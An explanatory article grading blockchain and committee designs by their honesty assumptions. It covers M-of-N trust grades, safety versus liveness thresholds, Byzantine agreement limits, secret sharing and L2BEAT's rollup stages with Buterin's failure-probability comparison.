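# Trust Models and Honesty Assumptions: How to Grade Blockchain Systems and AI Oversight

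## What a trust model is

A trust model describes whom a system depends on. It specifies how many parties must behave as expected for the system to work, how large a group they come from, and what harm follows if too few of them do. Blockchain designers use trust models to compare their systems with one another and with institutions such as banks. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies, so that no single bank or company controls it. The best known is Bitcoin, which its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, announced in 2008.

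Advocates of blockchains often call them "trustless". Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, wrote in *Visions, Part 2* (2015) that the average enthusiast, asked for the technology's main advantage, would answer that it does not require trust. His essay "Trust Models" (August 2020), reprinted in his 2022 book *Proof of Stake* with the year misprinted as 2021, replaces that yes-or-no claim with a scale. He concedes that blockchain applications always require some trust, but some require much less than others, and a designer who wants to rely less on people needs a way to compare them. The same comparison works for any arrangement whose outcome depends on other people's conduct, including the auditing and licensing of companies that build AI.

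### Trust as an assumption

Buterin defines trust as "the use of any assumptions about the behavior of other people", which is deliberately broad. Someone who walks down a street without keeping two metres from every stranger assumes that very few strangers are deranged and that the people who run the legal system will keep deterring the rest. Someone who runs a program assumes that its author wrote it honestly, or at least that enough other people have read the code for one of them to notice a fault. Someone who buys food assumes that others will keep finding it worthwhile to grow it.

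Trust in Buterin's sense does not depend on confidence, so a person who distrusts the only bank in town but keeps money there still trusts it. Other fields use the word differently, and Becker and Bodó, in *Trust / trustless*, blame that variety for much of the confusion in discussions of digital technology. Szabo (2001), in *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, credits Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others with the proposal to replace "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". A "trusted third party" then becomes a party that can hurt you. Szabo notes that the substitution fails for well-informed trust, as when someone trusts a piece of armour because testers have shot at it. It works well for trust models, and it explains why a designer counts trust as a drawback.

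To analyse a system, Buterin asks four questions:

1. How many people must behave as you expect?
2. Out of how many?
3. What motives must they have? Must they be altruistic, or will the pursuit of profit do? Must they act without coordinating?
4. How badly does the system fail if they do not behave?

The answers to questions 1 and 2 give a grade of the form "M of N", where N is the size of the group and M is the number of members who must behave.

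### The six grades

Buterin distinguishes six grades. The simplest is 1 of 1, in which the system works if and only if a single actor does what users expect. An exchange that holds its customers' coins in its own accounts is an example. Buterin calls this the traditional "centralized" model and treats it as the one blockchains have to improve on.

N of N means that everyone in the group must behave. A multi-signature wallet, for example, is an account that pays out only when a set number of keyholders sign. If its owners set that number to all of them, one lost key stops every payment. Buterin calls N of N the "dystopian" world and ranks it below a single trusted party, because its users rely on many actors and have no backup for any of them. Each added party makes the system more likely to fail. If each operator of a service does the job 95 percent of the time, and each fails independently,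 a system that needs ten of them at once works about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power).

Blockchains have the grade N/2 of N, which requires a majority to behave. On Ethereum, the group is made up of validators, who put up coins as a deposit, check and vote on new blocks of transactions, and lose coins if they cheat. On Bitcoin, it is made up of miners, who use computing power instead. Anyone who controls a majority can carry out a "51% attack", reversing past transactions or keeping other people's transactions out. The grade improves as N grows, and Buterin thinks much less of a chain dominated by a few miners or validators. Influence depends on computing power or coins, so a chain with thousands of participants can have an effective N of five or six.

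A few-of-N system needs a small, fixed number of participants to behave as expected, however large the group is. Buterin's example is the data availability check, in which many small computers each download a few random pieces of a new block. If enough of them do so, together they hold everything needed to rebuild the block.

A 1-of-N system needs only one of its N participants to behave as expected. The standard example is a rollup, a system that processes transactions outside a main blockchain and posts the results to it. On an "optimistic" rollup, the posted results stand unless somebody submits a fraud proof, which is evidence that a result is false. A program on the blockchain checks this evidence automatically, so a single alert watcher protects everyone. Buterin puts trusted setups in the same grade, though usually with a smaller N. In a trusted setup, several people jointly create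 secret numbers, and the result is sound if even one of them destroys their share.

At 0 of N, a user depends on no one else, for example when they validate a block by rerunning its transactions on their own computer.

Buterin places 1 of N much nearer to 0 of N than to a majority system or a single trusted party. A user of a 1-of-N system usually deals with one actor at a time, like a customer of a centralized system, but can switch to another if that actor vanishes or turns malicious, which the customer cannot do.

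Buterin has another reason not to put much value on the last step, from 1 of N to 0 of N. Even people who check every block themselves run software that others wrote, and they rely on a few people somewhere to find its bugs. The software therefore has a few-of-N trust model of its own, and Buterin compares working to get some other part from 1 of N to 0 of N with fitting a steel door to a house whose windows are open. Georgiadis (2021), in *Reflections on Trusting 'Trustlessness' in the era of "Crypto"/Blockchains*, goes further. He argues that the average user cannot check a codebase of a million lines, and that a corrupt architect could produce a design that is formally sound but still exploitable, which verifying the code might never reveal. Fixing a bug in the protocol itself also requires many people to agree on the fix, so the system still depends on human behaviour. These are good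 arguments against the word "trustless", but they do less to undermine the scale, as long as "0 of N" describes one step, such as checking a block, and not the whole system.

### Motives, and the word "honest"

Two systems with the same grade can require quite different things of people. Searching a rollup for false results is "slightly altruistic" by default, as Buterin puts it, because the watcher pays for the computing and everyone benefits. How altruistic it is depends on how heavy the computation is, and designers can change the incentives so that searchers recover their costs. Helping strangers withdraw their money from a rollup becomes rational once the system can pay a tiny fee for it. Coordination matters most in systems that rely on an honest majority, because a thousand validators who would each refuse to cheat alone give little protection if they can agree to cheat together.

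Engineers use the single word "honest" for most of this. *Trust-efficient design*, a post on the research forum of Arbitrum, a rollup built on Ethereum, defines an honest party as one that aspires to do the right thing, is able to do it, and is willing to put in the effort. The post shortens this to honest, competent and diligent. A well-meaning watcher does not count as honest if its software crashes or if it stops looking after a quiet year. Counting every member of a group who would never take a bribe will therefore overestimate how many are honest.

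*Trust-efficient design* also gives the standard form of a trust assumption: if these parties are dishonest, then this bad outcome can happen. A full statement specifies both the parties and the harm. For example, "at least seven of the ten committee members are honest" is incomplete without the harm that six honest members would fail to prevent. An approval rule such as "seven of ten must sign" is a procedure rather than a trust assumption, and the number of honest signers needed depends on the harm in question.

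### Safety and liveness

Harms come in two main kinds. In a safety failure, something happens that the system exists to prevent, such as an invalid block entering the chain. In a liveness failure, users temporarily cannot do something they should be able to do, such as withdraw coins, get a transaction into a block or read the record.

One system can have different grades for safety and liveness. If a wallet needs signatures from all ten of its keyholders, its liveness, or ability to make payments, is N of N because any one of them can block a payment. Its safety, or protection against theft, is 1 of N because a thief needs every signature and a single honest keyholder can refuse. The same rule is very poor for liveness and close to ideal for safety.

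Buterin grades several "layer 2" systems this way. These systems sit on top of a main blockchain and give it more capacity. He writes "big N" for the participants of the main blockchain and "small N" for those of the layer 2 system. He counts a liveness failure only when coins are stuck for a significant time.

| System | Trust needed for liveness | Trust needed for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Payment channel (two parties trade privately and settle on the main chain) | 1 of 1: the other party can freeze the funds for a while | N/2 of big N |
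| Plasma (an operator keeps a side ledger and posts summaries), one operator | 1 of 1 | N/2 of big N |
| Plasma, several elected operators | N/2 of small N | N/2 of big N |
| Optimistic rollup | 1 of 1 or N/2 of small N, depending on the operator | N/2 of big N |
| ZK rollup (posts a mathematical proof with each batch of results) | 1 of small N | no risk |
| ZK rollup with an easier way to withdraw | no risk | no risk |

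In a payment channel, or on a Plasma chain with one operator, a single party can temporarily block a user's access to their money, but stealing it would take a majority of the main blockchain. Either "1 of 1" or "N/2 of N" alone would hide this difference. As Buterin notes elsewhere in the essay, the "no risk" entries hold only if the software is correct, and everyone relies on a few people to catch its bugs.

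Buterin defines liveness failures as temporary, but he ends by telling readers to ask whether a broken assumption would mean waiting hours or days, or having assets stuck forever. The difference matters because an owner whose coins can never be moved has lost as much as if they had been stolen.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

People built 1-of-N systems long before the term existed. *Untraceable Electronic Mail Return Addresses and Digital Pseudonyms* (Chaum, 1981) proposed the mix, a computer that collects a batch of encrypted messages and passes them on so that an observer cannot match senders to recipients. When a message goes through a chain of mixes, any single mix can keep the link between sender and recipient secret. Twenty years later, Szabo pointed out that although any one of the N mixes protects privacy, all N must work or the message gets lost. He thought this tradeoff was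 worthwhile, since a sender can resend a lost message but nobody can take back a leaked secret. In Chaum's design, a sender who keeps signed receipts can also supply substantial evidence of which mix failed to pass a message on.

The assumption that a majority or larger fraction of participants is honest comes from research on reliable computers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, although some of them are traitors. The loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while the traitors "may do anything they wish", including telling one general to attack and another to retreat. If traitors can lie about what others said, the loyal generals can be sure of agreement only when they make up more than two-thirds of the total. With unforgeable signed messages, they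 can agree despite any number of traitors. Engineers now call a system "Byzantine fault tolerant" if it keeps working when some of its parts misbehave in arbitrary ways.

In Cryptobern's *Asymmetric distributed trust*, a cryptography group at the University of Bern calls the traditional approach "trust by numbers", in which any subset of the parties up to a certain size may misbehave and every participant makes the same assumption about which subsets those are. The M-of-N grades rely on this shared assumption. Ripple, a payment network, tried instead to let each participant choose whom to rely on, so two users may face different values of N. The group reports that several researchers have refuted the claim that Ripple's protocol reliably brings its participants to agreement.

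Szabo argued that designers should try to eliminate the need for trust. His example was the certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. Designers of web security had simply assumed that such a company would exist, and it turned out to be the most expensive part of the system. A certificate cost several hundred dollars, while the security software cost a few dollars. Szabo advised designers to find every third party that a design assumes, write down exactly what each is and is not expected to do, estimate its cost and risk, and build the rest of the system around the cheapest and safest set. Buterin calls this kind of work trust minimization. Szabo also held that no protocol is entirely free of such assumptions, as Buterin would concede about blockchains.

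In 2012, Wolinsky, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues named the 1-of-N grade "anytrust" in *Scalable Anonymous Group Communication in the Anytrust Model*. They based the word on anycast, a way of sending a message to any one of several recipients. Their users send anonymous messages through a small set of servers and assume that at least one server is honest, without having to know which. They compared this with Tor, a widely used anonymity network, where a user's traffic typically passes through three relays and two bad ones are enough to expose the user. Ten well-chosen servers may be much safer, because all ten would have to collude.

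The same researchers built anytrust into a new version of Dissent, an existing anonymity system. It served more than 5,000 users at once in tests, but the researchers listed several weaknesses. The honest server has to be run by someone "honest, technically competent, and uncompromised", so an honest operator isn't enough if an intruder has taken over the machine. Dissent also stops completely when a single server goes offline, so it is 1 of N for anonymity and N of N for staying up. In *Dissent in Numbers* (2012), Wolinsky, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues expected that known techniques could let the system survive f failed servers, but anonymity would then probably depend on at least f + 1 honest servers instead of one. A malicious group leader could falsely claim that up to f honest servers had failed and replace them with dishonest ones.

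## Working out how many parties must be honest

The Dissent paper expects each failed server that the system tolerates to add one to the number of servers that must be honest. The same tradeoff arises wherever several people share a decision, and a grader can work it out by counting. The grader first writes down the event the system must prevent, the event that must stay possible, and who can cause or block each of them.

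*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a company that signs its cheques with a secret digital key. The company needs to prevent forged cheques but still be able to pay genuine bills. If every executive has a copy of the key, any one of them can pay a bill or forge a cheque. If all the executives must take part, any one of them can block a forgery, but can also block the rent payment. Shamir's "standard solution" is to require three signatures per cheque. A dishonest executive then needs two accomplices, and the company can pay its bills as long as three executives are available.

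The people who can cause an event may differ from the people who are supposed to approve it. Shamir's scheme splits the signing key into pieces, any three of which can sign a cheque, and he suggests that a company could give its president three pieces and each vice-president two. Signing would still take three pieces, but the president could forge a cheque alone. The list of people who could forge a cheque should also include whoever controls the signing device, which builds a temporary copy of the key for each cheque and then destroys it. Someone who could tamper with the device to save that copy would need no accomplices.

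### From the approval rule to the honesty assumption

Suppose a group has N members and an action goes ahead when k of them approve it. Honest members never approve a wrong action, so a wrong action needs k bad members. The group stays safe with up to k − 1 bad members, which means at least N − k + 1 must be honest. A right action also needs k approvals, so it can go ahead even if N − k members refuse or are unable to approve it.

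Dissent fits this pattern. A system that keeps running after f of its N servers fail has to work with the remaining k = N − f. This makes N − k + 1 equal to f + 1, the figure Wolinsky and colleagues expected.

| Approval rule | Honest members needed for safety (N − k + 1) | Bad members tolerated for safety (k − 1) | Willing members needed for liveness (k) | Unwilling or absent members tolerated for liveness (N − k) | Tolerated in total (N − 1) |
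|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1-of-3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3-of-3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 6-of-8 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 7 |

A k-of-N group can tolerate k − 1 bad members and N − k absent ones, so the two tolerances always add up to N − 1. Raising k by one lets the group survive one more bad member but one fewer absentee. Only a larger N can improve both, as in the step from 2-of-3 to 5-of-9, and it helps only if the new members are about as honest and diligent as the old ones. If a rollup's security council, a small committee that can override or upgrade the rollup's code, uses a 6-of-8 rule, three honest members can stop a malicious upgrade, but three absent members can also stop an urgent repair.

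The two columns of tolerated members count different kinds of failure. A member who has lost their key counts only against liveness, and a member who signs whatever arrives counts only against safety. A malicious member can sign wrong actions and refuse to sign right ones, so they count against both. The number of malicious members a group can tolerate without losing either property is therefore the smaller of the two tolerances. That is four for 5-of-9 but only two for 6-of-8.

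Shamir's scheme can withstand its maximum number of lost pieces and its maximum number of stolen pieces at the same time. If nine people hold the pieces of a key and any five pieces rebuild it, a fire can destroy four pieces while thieves copy four of the remaining five. The owners can still rebuild the key from the five surviving pieces, and the thieves are one piece short.

For a 2-of-3 threshold in Shamir's scheme, the owner draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the height of the secret number. If the secret is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, its heights at 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16, and these are the three pieces. Two members with 10 and 16 can work out the slope and follow the line back to 7. One member with only the 10 learns nothing, because a line through that point could cross the axis at any height.

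For larger k, the owner uses a polynomial of degree k − 1, a curve that takes k points to determine. Shamir does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that every possible secret is equally likely to someone who has k − 1 pieces. To secure a cabinet with physical locks so that any six of eleven scientists can open it but no five can, the lab would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

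### Approval rules and honesty assumptions

"N of N" can describe an approval rule or an honesty assumption, and confusing the two reverses the grade. A system with an N-of-N approval rule, like the wallet with ten keyholders, has a 1-of-N honesty assumption for safety and an N-of-N assumption for liveness. A 1-of-N approval rule has the reverse: every member must be honest for safety, and one willing member is enough for liveness. This is why the safety and liveness entries are swapped between the 3-of-3 and 1-of-3 rows of the table. When Buterin ranks 1 of N just below trusting nobody, he means the assumption. A licensing scheme in which any one of several certifiers may approve a product has a 1-of-N rule, so its protection against unsafe products depends on all of them being honest.

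The same reversal occurs when a program collects information instead of approvals. *Distributed Protocols and Heterogeneous Trust* (Sheff, van Renesse and Myers, 2014) compares two ways of handling messages from three computers. A program that accepts whichever message arrives first gets an answer unless all three computers fail, but any one of them can give it a false answer. A program that waits for three identical messages accepts a false answer only if all three computers are corrupt, but any one of them can leave it with no answer. The second program can at least detect contradictory messages, which a user can then investigate.

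### When nobody counts the votes

The table assumes that somebody counts the approvals and that everyone accepts the count. A bank clerk or a program on a blockchain can do this. Members who have only each other's word face a harder problem, because a traitor can tell one colleague he votes yes and another he votes no.

Suppose that four members, one of whom may be a traitor, vote on whether to make a payment. They cannot wait for all four votes, because the traitor may never send one, so each member acts on three matching votes. One honest member cannot see three votes for paying while another sees three against, because any two groups of three drawn from four people have at least two people in common (3 + 3 − 4 = 2). Both of those people would have had to vote both ways, which only a traitor would do, and there is at most one traitor.

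Three members are too few to tolerate one traitor. Each can wait for only two votes, and two groups of two drawn from three members may share only one member. If that member is the traitor, one honest member pays and the other refuses.

Lecture slides from Stanford give the general formula. If members act on T matching votes out of N, any two groups of T voters share at least 2T − N members. The system is safe as long as at least one shared member is honest, so it tolerates up to 2T − N − 1 bad members for safety. For liveness, it tolerates up to N − T. With N = 4 and T = 3, both limits are 1. With a trusted counter, a 3-of-4 rule would tolerate two bad members for safety.

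Without a counter, the safety tolerance plus twice the liveness tolerance equals N − 1. Each additional absent member the group can tolerate therefore reduces the number of bad members it can tolerate by two, instead of by one as with a counter. Setting both tolerances to f gives 3f = N − 1, or N = 3f + 1.

Roughgarden (2021), in *Foundations of Blockchains*, derives the same limit by considering a single honest member. She can wait for only N − f replies, because f traitors may never answer. But the f members who have not replied may be honest members whose messages are late, so all f traitors may be among those who did reply. She can rely on the replies only if most come from honest members, so f must be less than half of N − f, which means less than a third of N.

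A cleverer procedure would not help. The blog Decentralized Thoughts, in *On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n=3f in partial synchrony* (2019), sets out the classic proof, which compares three situations involving parties A, B and C:

1. C has crashed, and A and B both start with the value 1. They cannot wait for C forever, so they settle on 1.
2. A has crashed, and B and C both start with 0. They settle on 0.
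3. Nobody has crashed, but A starts with 1, C starts with 0, messages between A and C are running late, and B is a traitor. B behaves towards A as if his value were 1 and towards C as if it were 0.

In the third situation, A sees exactly what she saw in the first, so she settles on 1. C sees exactly what he saw in the second, so he settles on 0. The two honest parties disagree, and they could not have detected this with any procedure, because neither had evidence to tell the situations apart. The proof also covers larger groups if A, B and C each stand for a block of up to f members.

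The proof holds even if every message carries an unforgeable signature. Lamport and colleagues show that generals who sign their messages can cope with any number of traitors, but their result assumes that every message arrives and that a general can tell when one is missing. Without that assumption, signatures aren't enough. A signature lets A prove that B lied, but only after she has seen what B sent to C, and in the third situation she settles before that message reaches her.

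Their method for unsigned messages shows why a fourth general helps. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant reports it to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different orders, all three lieutenants have the same three versions and make the same choice.

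A traitor relies on telling different people different things, which a public record prevents. Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012) note that an honest majority is enough when there is a channel on which everyone hears the same statements. A committee that votes through a program on an existing blockchain has such a channel, so the k-of-N table applies to it. The committee also depends on the blockchain's honesty assumption about its own validators.

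### Why blockchains use both one half and one third

Bitcoin needs an honest majority of computing power, but Tendermint, a voting protocol that the Cosmos network uses, needs faulty participants to have less than a third of the voting power. *The threshold adversary* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2019) lists both limits among the standard ones. The choice between them depends mostly on what designers assume about their network.

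If every message arrives within a known time, one honest party can warn all the others before they act, and a group of 2f + 1 can survive f traitors. If messages may be late by an unknown amount, a member cannot tell a silent member from a slow connection, and the group needs 3f + 1. Roughgarden considers the first assumption unreasonable for a system on the scale of the internet, which suffers long outages. Designers also have to decide what should happen during an outage. The traditional choice, which Tendermint follows, is to stop adding transactions until the network recovers, so that liveness fails and safety holds. Bitcoin and similar chains keep adding transactions but may later have to reverse some of them.

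Bitcoin's one-half threshold therefore depends on the network as well as on participants' honesty. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023) prove in *Permissionless Consensus* that when messages may be late and participants may come and go without notice, no protocol can reliably get them to agree, even if nobody cheats. The protocol cannot distinguish participants who have left from those whose messages are slow. If it has a list of participants who have put up coins, and the honest ones all stay online, it can tolerate cheaters holding up to a third of the coins. Buterin's single grade of N/2 of N for all blockchains leaves out these conditions.

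Some writers, including Buterin, also mention a limit of 99 percent. Neu, Sridhar and Tas explain in *Beyond 51% attacks* that this limit depends on the clients, the people and programs that read a blockchain without voting on it, such as a shop waiting for a payment. Clients who reliably pass on the messages they receive can expose validators who tell different people different things. Under favourable conditions, including a network that delivers messages on time and validators who never go offline, a designer can then raise the tolerance for either safety or liveness to 99 percent while keeping the other at 50 percent. A blockchain's resilience therefore has to be stated as two numbers, one for safety and one for liveness.

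### Many to approve, one to delay

Under a single k-of-N rule, any k members can approve an action and any N − k + 1 can block it, so changing k changes both powers. Shamir warned that a group can become paralysed if every member has a veto. Designers can make the two powers less dependent on each other by setting a separate threshold for each and by letting objectors delay an action without cancelling it.

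Under a plain 3-of-9 rule, any three members of a nine-member committee can approve a payment, so three dishonest members can steal the money. If each payment instead waits a week, during which any one member can send it to an adjudicator who decides whether the objection is justified, the theft fails as long as one of the other six members notices and objects and the adjudicator rules correctly. A genuine payment still needs only three willing members. A hostile member can delay it by forcing a hearing but cannot block it permanently.

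The committee gets past the N − 1 limit because it accepts a delay, which is a milder harm, and adds an adjudicator from outside the group. If the adjudicator is corrupt, the extra protection is gone. If there is no adjudicator and one objection is final, the committee is back to an N-of-N rule.

A waiting period in which any one member can object works as an N-of-N approval rule that treats silence as consent. Absent members no longer block a payment, which is good for liveness, but a theft will go through if the whole committee stops checking.

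Arbitrum's *Trust-efficient design* describes such a split in an optimistic rollup, whose results normally become final after a week unless a watcher proves them false. The post proposes letting a quorum of the committee that stores the rollup's data confirm results at once. A corrupt quorum could use this power to wreck the chain, but it could already do so by abusing its control of the data, so users get faster confirmation without trusting anybody new. The argument is sound only if the same quorum holds both powers and the damage would be as bad either way. If the committee could confirm results with fewer members than it needs to abuse the data, users would be accepting a new and weaker assumption.

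### When participants trust different people

Counting works best when the members are interchangeable, and often they are not. *Consensus in blockchains* (Cachin, 2024) describes a vault at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, that releases a key only with the cooperation of an offline party, enough human approvers (5 of 20, for example) and every one of a set of servers. A thief has to overcome all three safeguards, so the key is safe if the offline party is honest, or if 16 of the 20 approvers are, or if a single server is. A legitimate withdrawal needs the offline party, five approvers and every server to cooperate. No single M of N describes the vault, but it can still be graded by asking who can cause and who can block each event.

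Users of some systems can choose their own assumptions, unlike Coinbase's customers, who all face the same vault. In the simple voting model above, two users who each wait for 67 of 100 votes are safe from conflicting results until 34 members vote both ways, and have to wait if 34 members go silent. If they each wait for 90 votes instead, they are safe until 80 members vote both ways, but 11 silent members are enough to leave them waiting. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019) builds this choice into a full protocol whose clients can hold different assumptions about the same set of voters. *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum* (2023) also lets each client choose separate limits for safety and liveness.

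Participants may also disagree about who is likely to fail. In an example from Sheff and colleagues, Alice is building an app that must agree on data with Bob's. She relies on Carol, Dave and Eve, with whom she has contracts, but fears Bob may lie. The other four do not know Alice and think she may lie or crash, and they expect at most one crash among themselves. A conventional protocol that allowed for both kinds of failure would need at least nine participants. Sheff and colleagues show that a protocol designed around these suspicions can work with the five.

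If Bob and Carol both crash, Alice's assumptions are false. Sheff and colleagues call a participant whose assumptions are false a "chump" and one whose assumptions hold a "guru". They count a protocol as correct only if the chumps' errors cannot harm the gurus. When each participant makes its own assumptions, an arrangement called asymmetric trust, anyone grading a protocol has to specify which participants it protects.

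Cachin calls the same two groups "naive" and "wise", and illustrates them with six computers in a ring. Each computer assumes that it will not fail itself, that either of its two neighbours may fail but only on its own, and that any two of the three computers further away may fail together. So every computer allows for some pairs of failures, whereas a group that treated all its members alike would need seven to survive two traitors.

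The gain is smaller than it sounds, because the ring is sure to keep working after one failure but not after two. If the computers are numbered 1 to 6 around the ring and 3 and 4 fail, computers 1 and 6 are wise, since both failures are among their distant computers. Computers 2 and 5 are naive, because each has lost both a neighbour and a distant computer, so Cachin's guarantees do not cover them. Liveness also requires a "guild", a set of wise computers that contains a quorum for each of its members, and 1 and 6 are too few to form one. No other pair of failures leaves enough wise computers for a guild either.

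Ripple implements asymmetric trust through lists. Each computer counts only the votes of the computers on its own list, and any two lists must overlap. A foundation publishes a default list of 35. According to Cryptobern, Ripple's own researchers found in 2018 that if participants depart from the common list, the network may halt until somebody restarts it by hand. Stellar, a payment network that grew out of Ripple, also lets participants choose whom to trust. It halted in May 2019 because too few trustworthy computers were left to continue. A study found that its participants' separate choices had made it significantly centralised.

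## Estimating how often a committee fails

Counting members shows how many failures a committee can survive, but not how likely those failures are. A 6-of-8 committee of careless people may be riskier than one careful custodian. To compare them, a grader has to estimate how often each member fails and how often several fail at once. People who rate Ethereum rollups routinely make this comparison because rollup developers must decide how to divide power between a committee and code.

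### The stages of a rollup

A bug in a rollup's proof system, the code that checks its fraud proofs or mathematical proofs, could let a thief withdraw everyone's coins. Many rollups therefore let their security council overrule the code, but users then depend on the council as well. For example, Arbitrum's council can carry out an emergency upgrade without consulting the rollup's token holders, as L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) describes.

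L2BEAT is a research group that tracks rollups. *The Stages Framework* (2025), its guide to the ratings, traces them to a proposal that Buterin made in November 2022 and L2BEAT turned into a public scale in June 2023. The scale measures how far a rollup has moved from control by a few people to control by code. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, describes the stages by what the council may do:

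- At Stage 0, a simple majority of the council can overturn the proof system, so the proof system is only advisory.
- At Stage 1, overturning it takes at least 75 percent of the council, such as six of eight members. Enough members to block such a vote (three of the eight) must come from outside the organisation that runs the rollup.
- At Stage 2, the council can act only on a provable bug, such as two proof systems contradicting each other, and can only choose between the answers they gave.

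L2BEAT keeps the exact criteria in a forum document, also called *The Stages Framework*. Even a Stage 0 project has to post its results and data on Ethereum, publish software that can rebuild its ledger from that data, and run a working proof system. If it relies on fraud proofs, at least five outsiders must be able to submit them. Stage 1 requires a council of at least eight members from varied backgrounds who disclose their names or pseudonyms. Leaving bugs aside, nobody should be able to block a withdrawal forever or force through a false one without compromising at least 75 percent of the council. At Stage 2, anyone must be able to submit a fraud proof, and users must have at least 30 days to leave before an unwanted upgrade takes effect, unless the upgrade fixes a bug detected on the blockchain itself.

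L2BEAT proposed the general test in January 2025 and put it into force that July, because counting signatures had overrated some councils. L2BEAT's *Stages update* gives the example of OP Mainnet, a rollup whose council of 13 needed ten votes to act. The OP Foundation had an emergency power to switch the rollup to a mode in which only the Foundation could propose or challenge results. The Foundation could then have bribed four council members to do nothing, posted a false result, waited seven days and taken all the coins. The council had to act to stop this, so users' safety depended on how many members could be absent without preventing a vote from passing. A higher threshold would have made the theft easier, because under a 13-of-13 rule one bribe would have been enough.

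Some projects met the new test by giving small groups of council members extra powers. On Starknet, any three of the twelve members can take over producing proofs if the regular operator stops or censors users, so on paper ten members would have to refuse before users were stuck. L2BEAT doubts that this would work, since producing proofs takes a lot of infrastructure and nobody has specified how a censored user would reach the council. In late 2025, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* proposed that Stage 1 rollups should pass the general test even if the council never acts again. A forum commenter objected that this standard belongs at Stage 2, because it requires a system that needs no council rather than one that an honest council can repair. The objection is reasonable as a point about labels, but it is hard to count Starknet's members as honest, which includes being competent, until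 they have shown that they can run a prover.

In 2026 L2BEAT tightened one of its criteria and loosened another. In February it announced in *New Stage 1 requirements for L2 proving systems* that Stage 1 projects would have to publish the code that produces and checks their proofs, so that users can verify the code and take over if the operator disappears. In April it cut the minimum time for challenging a false result on a Stage 1 optimistic rollup from seven days to five, but Stage 2 rollups must still allow seven.

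L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* explains that the seven days guard against a majority of Ethereum's validators suppressing fraud proofs. Detecting such an attack and moving to a version of Ethereum without those validators would take about six days, and submitting the proof one more. L2BEAT concluded that Stage 1 did not need this protection, because its users already accept a more likely danger, a council that can change the code immediately.

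A higher stage does not guarantee a safer rollup. L2BEAT warns in its guide that a team can easily launch a very unsafe Stage 2 project, for example with an experimental proof system or unaudited code. The Defiant's *Aztec Reaches L2Beat Stage 2 After Governance Revokes Rollup Contract Ownership* reports that in 2026 Aztec, a privacy rollup, said it had reached Stage 2 after a governance vote gave up ownership of the rollup's contract. Freezing the code stops insiders from tampering with it, but also from repairing it in place. Whether users benefit depends on how often code fails compared with people.

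### Buterin's model

Buterin's post makes this comparison with a simple model in which each council member has a 10 percent chance of "breaking", independently of the others. A broken member both signs wrong actions and fails to sign right ones. The council is 4-of-7 at Stage 0 and 6-of-8 at Stage 1, and it has no influence at Stage 2. The proof system fails with probability q.

A Stage 0 rollup fails if at least four of the seven members break. There are 35 ways to choose four members from seven, and each combination has a probability of 0.1⁴ × 0.9³, so exactly four members break 0.255 percent of the time. Adding the smaller chances that five, six or seven break gives 0.2728 percent, or about one in 370. The quality of the proof system does not matter, because the council has full control.

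A Stage 1 rollup can fail in two ways. If six or more of the eight committee members break, they can impose a false result, which happens 0.0023 percent of the time. If three or more break, which happens 3.81 percent of the time, the others cannot gather the six votes needed to correct a faulty proof system. This does harm only when the proof system also fails, which has probability q. The total probability of failure is therefore 0.0381q + 0.0000234. A Stage 2 rollup fails whenever its proof system does, so its probability of failure is q.

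| Chance that the proof system fails | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27% | 0.38% | 10% | Stage 0 |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.040% | 1% | Stage 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.006% | 0.1% | Stage 1 |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.0024% | 0.001% | Stage 2 |

Setting the formulas equal gives the crossover points. For Stages 0 and 1, 0.0381q + 0.0000234 = 0.002728 gives q = 0.071, so Stage 1 is safer than Stage 0 if the proof system fails less than about 7.1 percent of the time. For Stages 1 and 2, q = 0.0381q + 0.0000234 gives q = 0.0000243, so Stage 2 is safer than Stage 1 only if the proof system fails less than about 0.0024 percent of the time, or once in 41,000.

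Buterin concludes that Stage 0 is almost never justified and that rollups should launch at Stage 1 or higher. He also thinks rushing to Stage 2 is a mistake, especially if it takes effort away from strengthening the proof system. He would like sites such as L2BEAT to show how well audited and mature a proof system is, next to the rollup's stage.

A failure rate of one in 41,000 is very hard to demonstrate. By a common statistical rule, showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below that level takes about 123,000 trials without a failure. If the probabilities are annual, that means 123,000 years of operating rollups. Buterin does not say what period his 10 percent covers, and the comparison makes sense only if q covers the same one. OP Mainnet launched its fraud proofs in June 2024, and the Foundation fell back on its emergency mode that August because of bugs. In August 2026, L2BEAT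 introduced an "ossification score" that uses a dataset of past exploits to measure how code hardens as it holds value over time, according to L2BEAT's *Publications*. The score may help rank proof systems, but a few years of history cannot confirm a rate this low.

The results are also sensitive to the 10 percent failure rate for each member. If each member fails 5 percent of the time, Stage 1 is safer than Stage 0 when q is below 3.3 percent, and Stage 2 is safer than Stage 1 only when q is below about 0.00004 percent. Halving the members' failure rate therefore means q must be about 60 times lower before removing the council makes the system safer.

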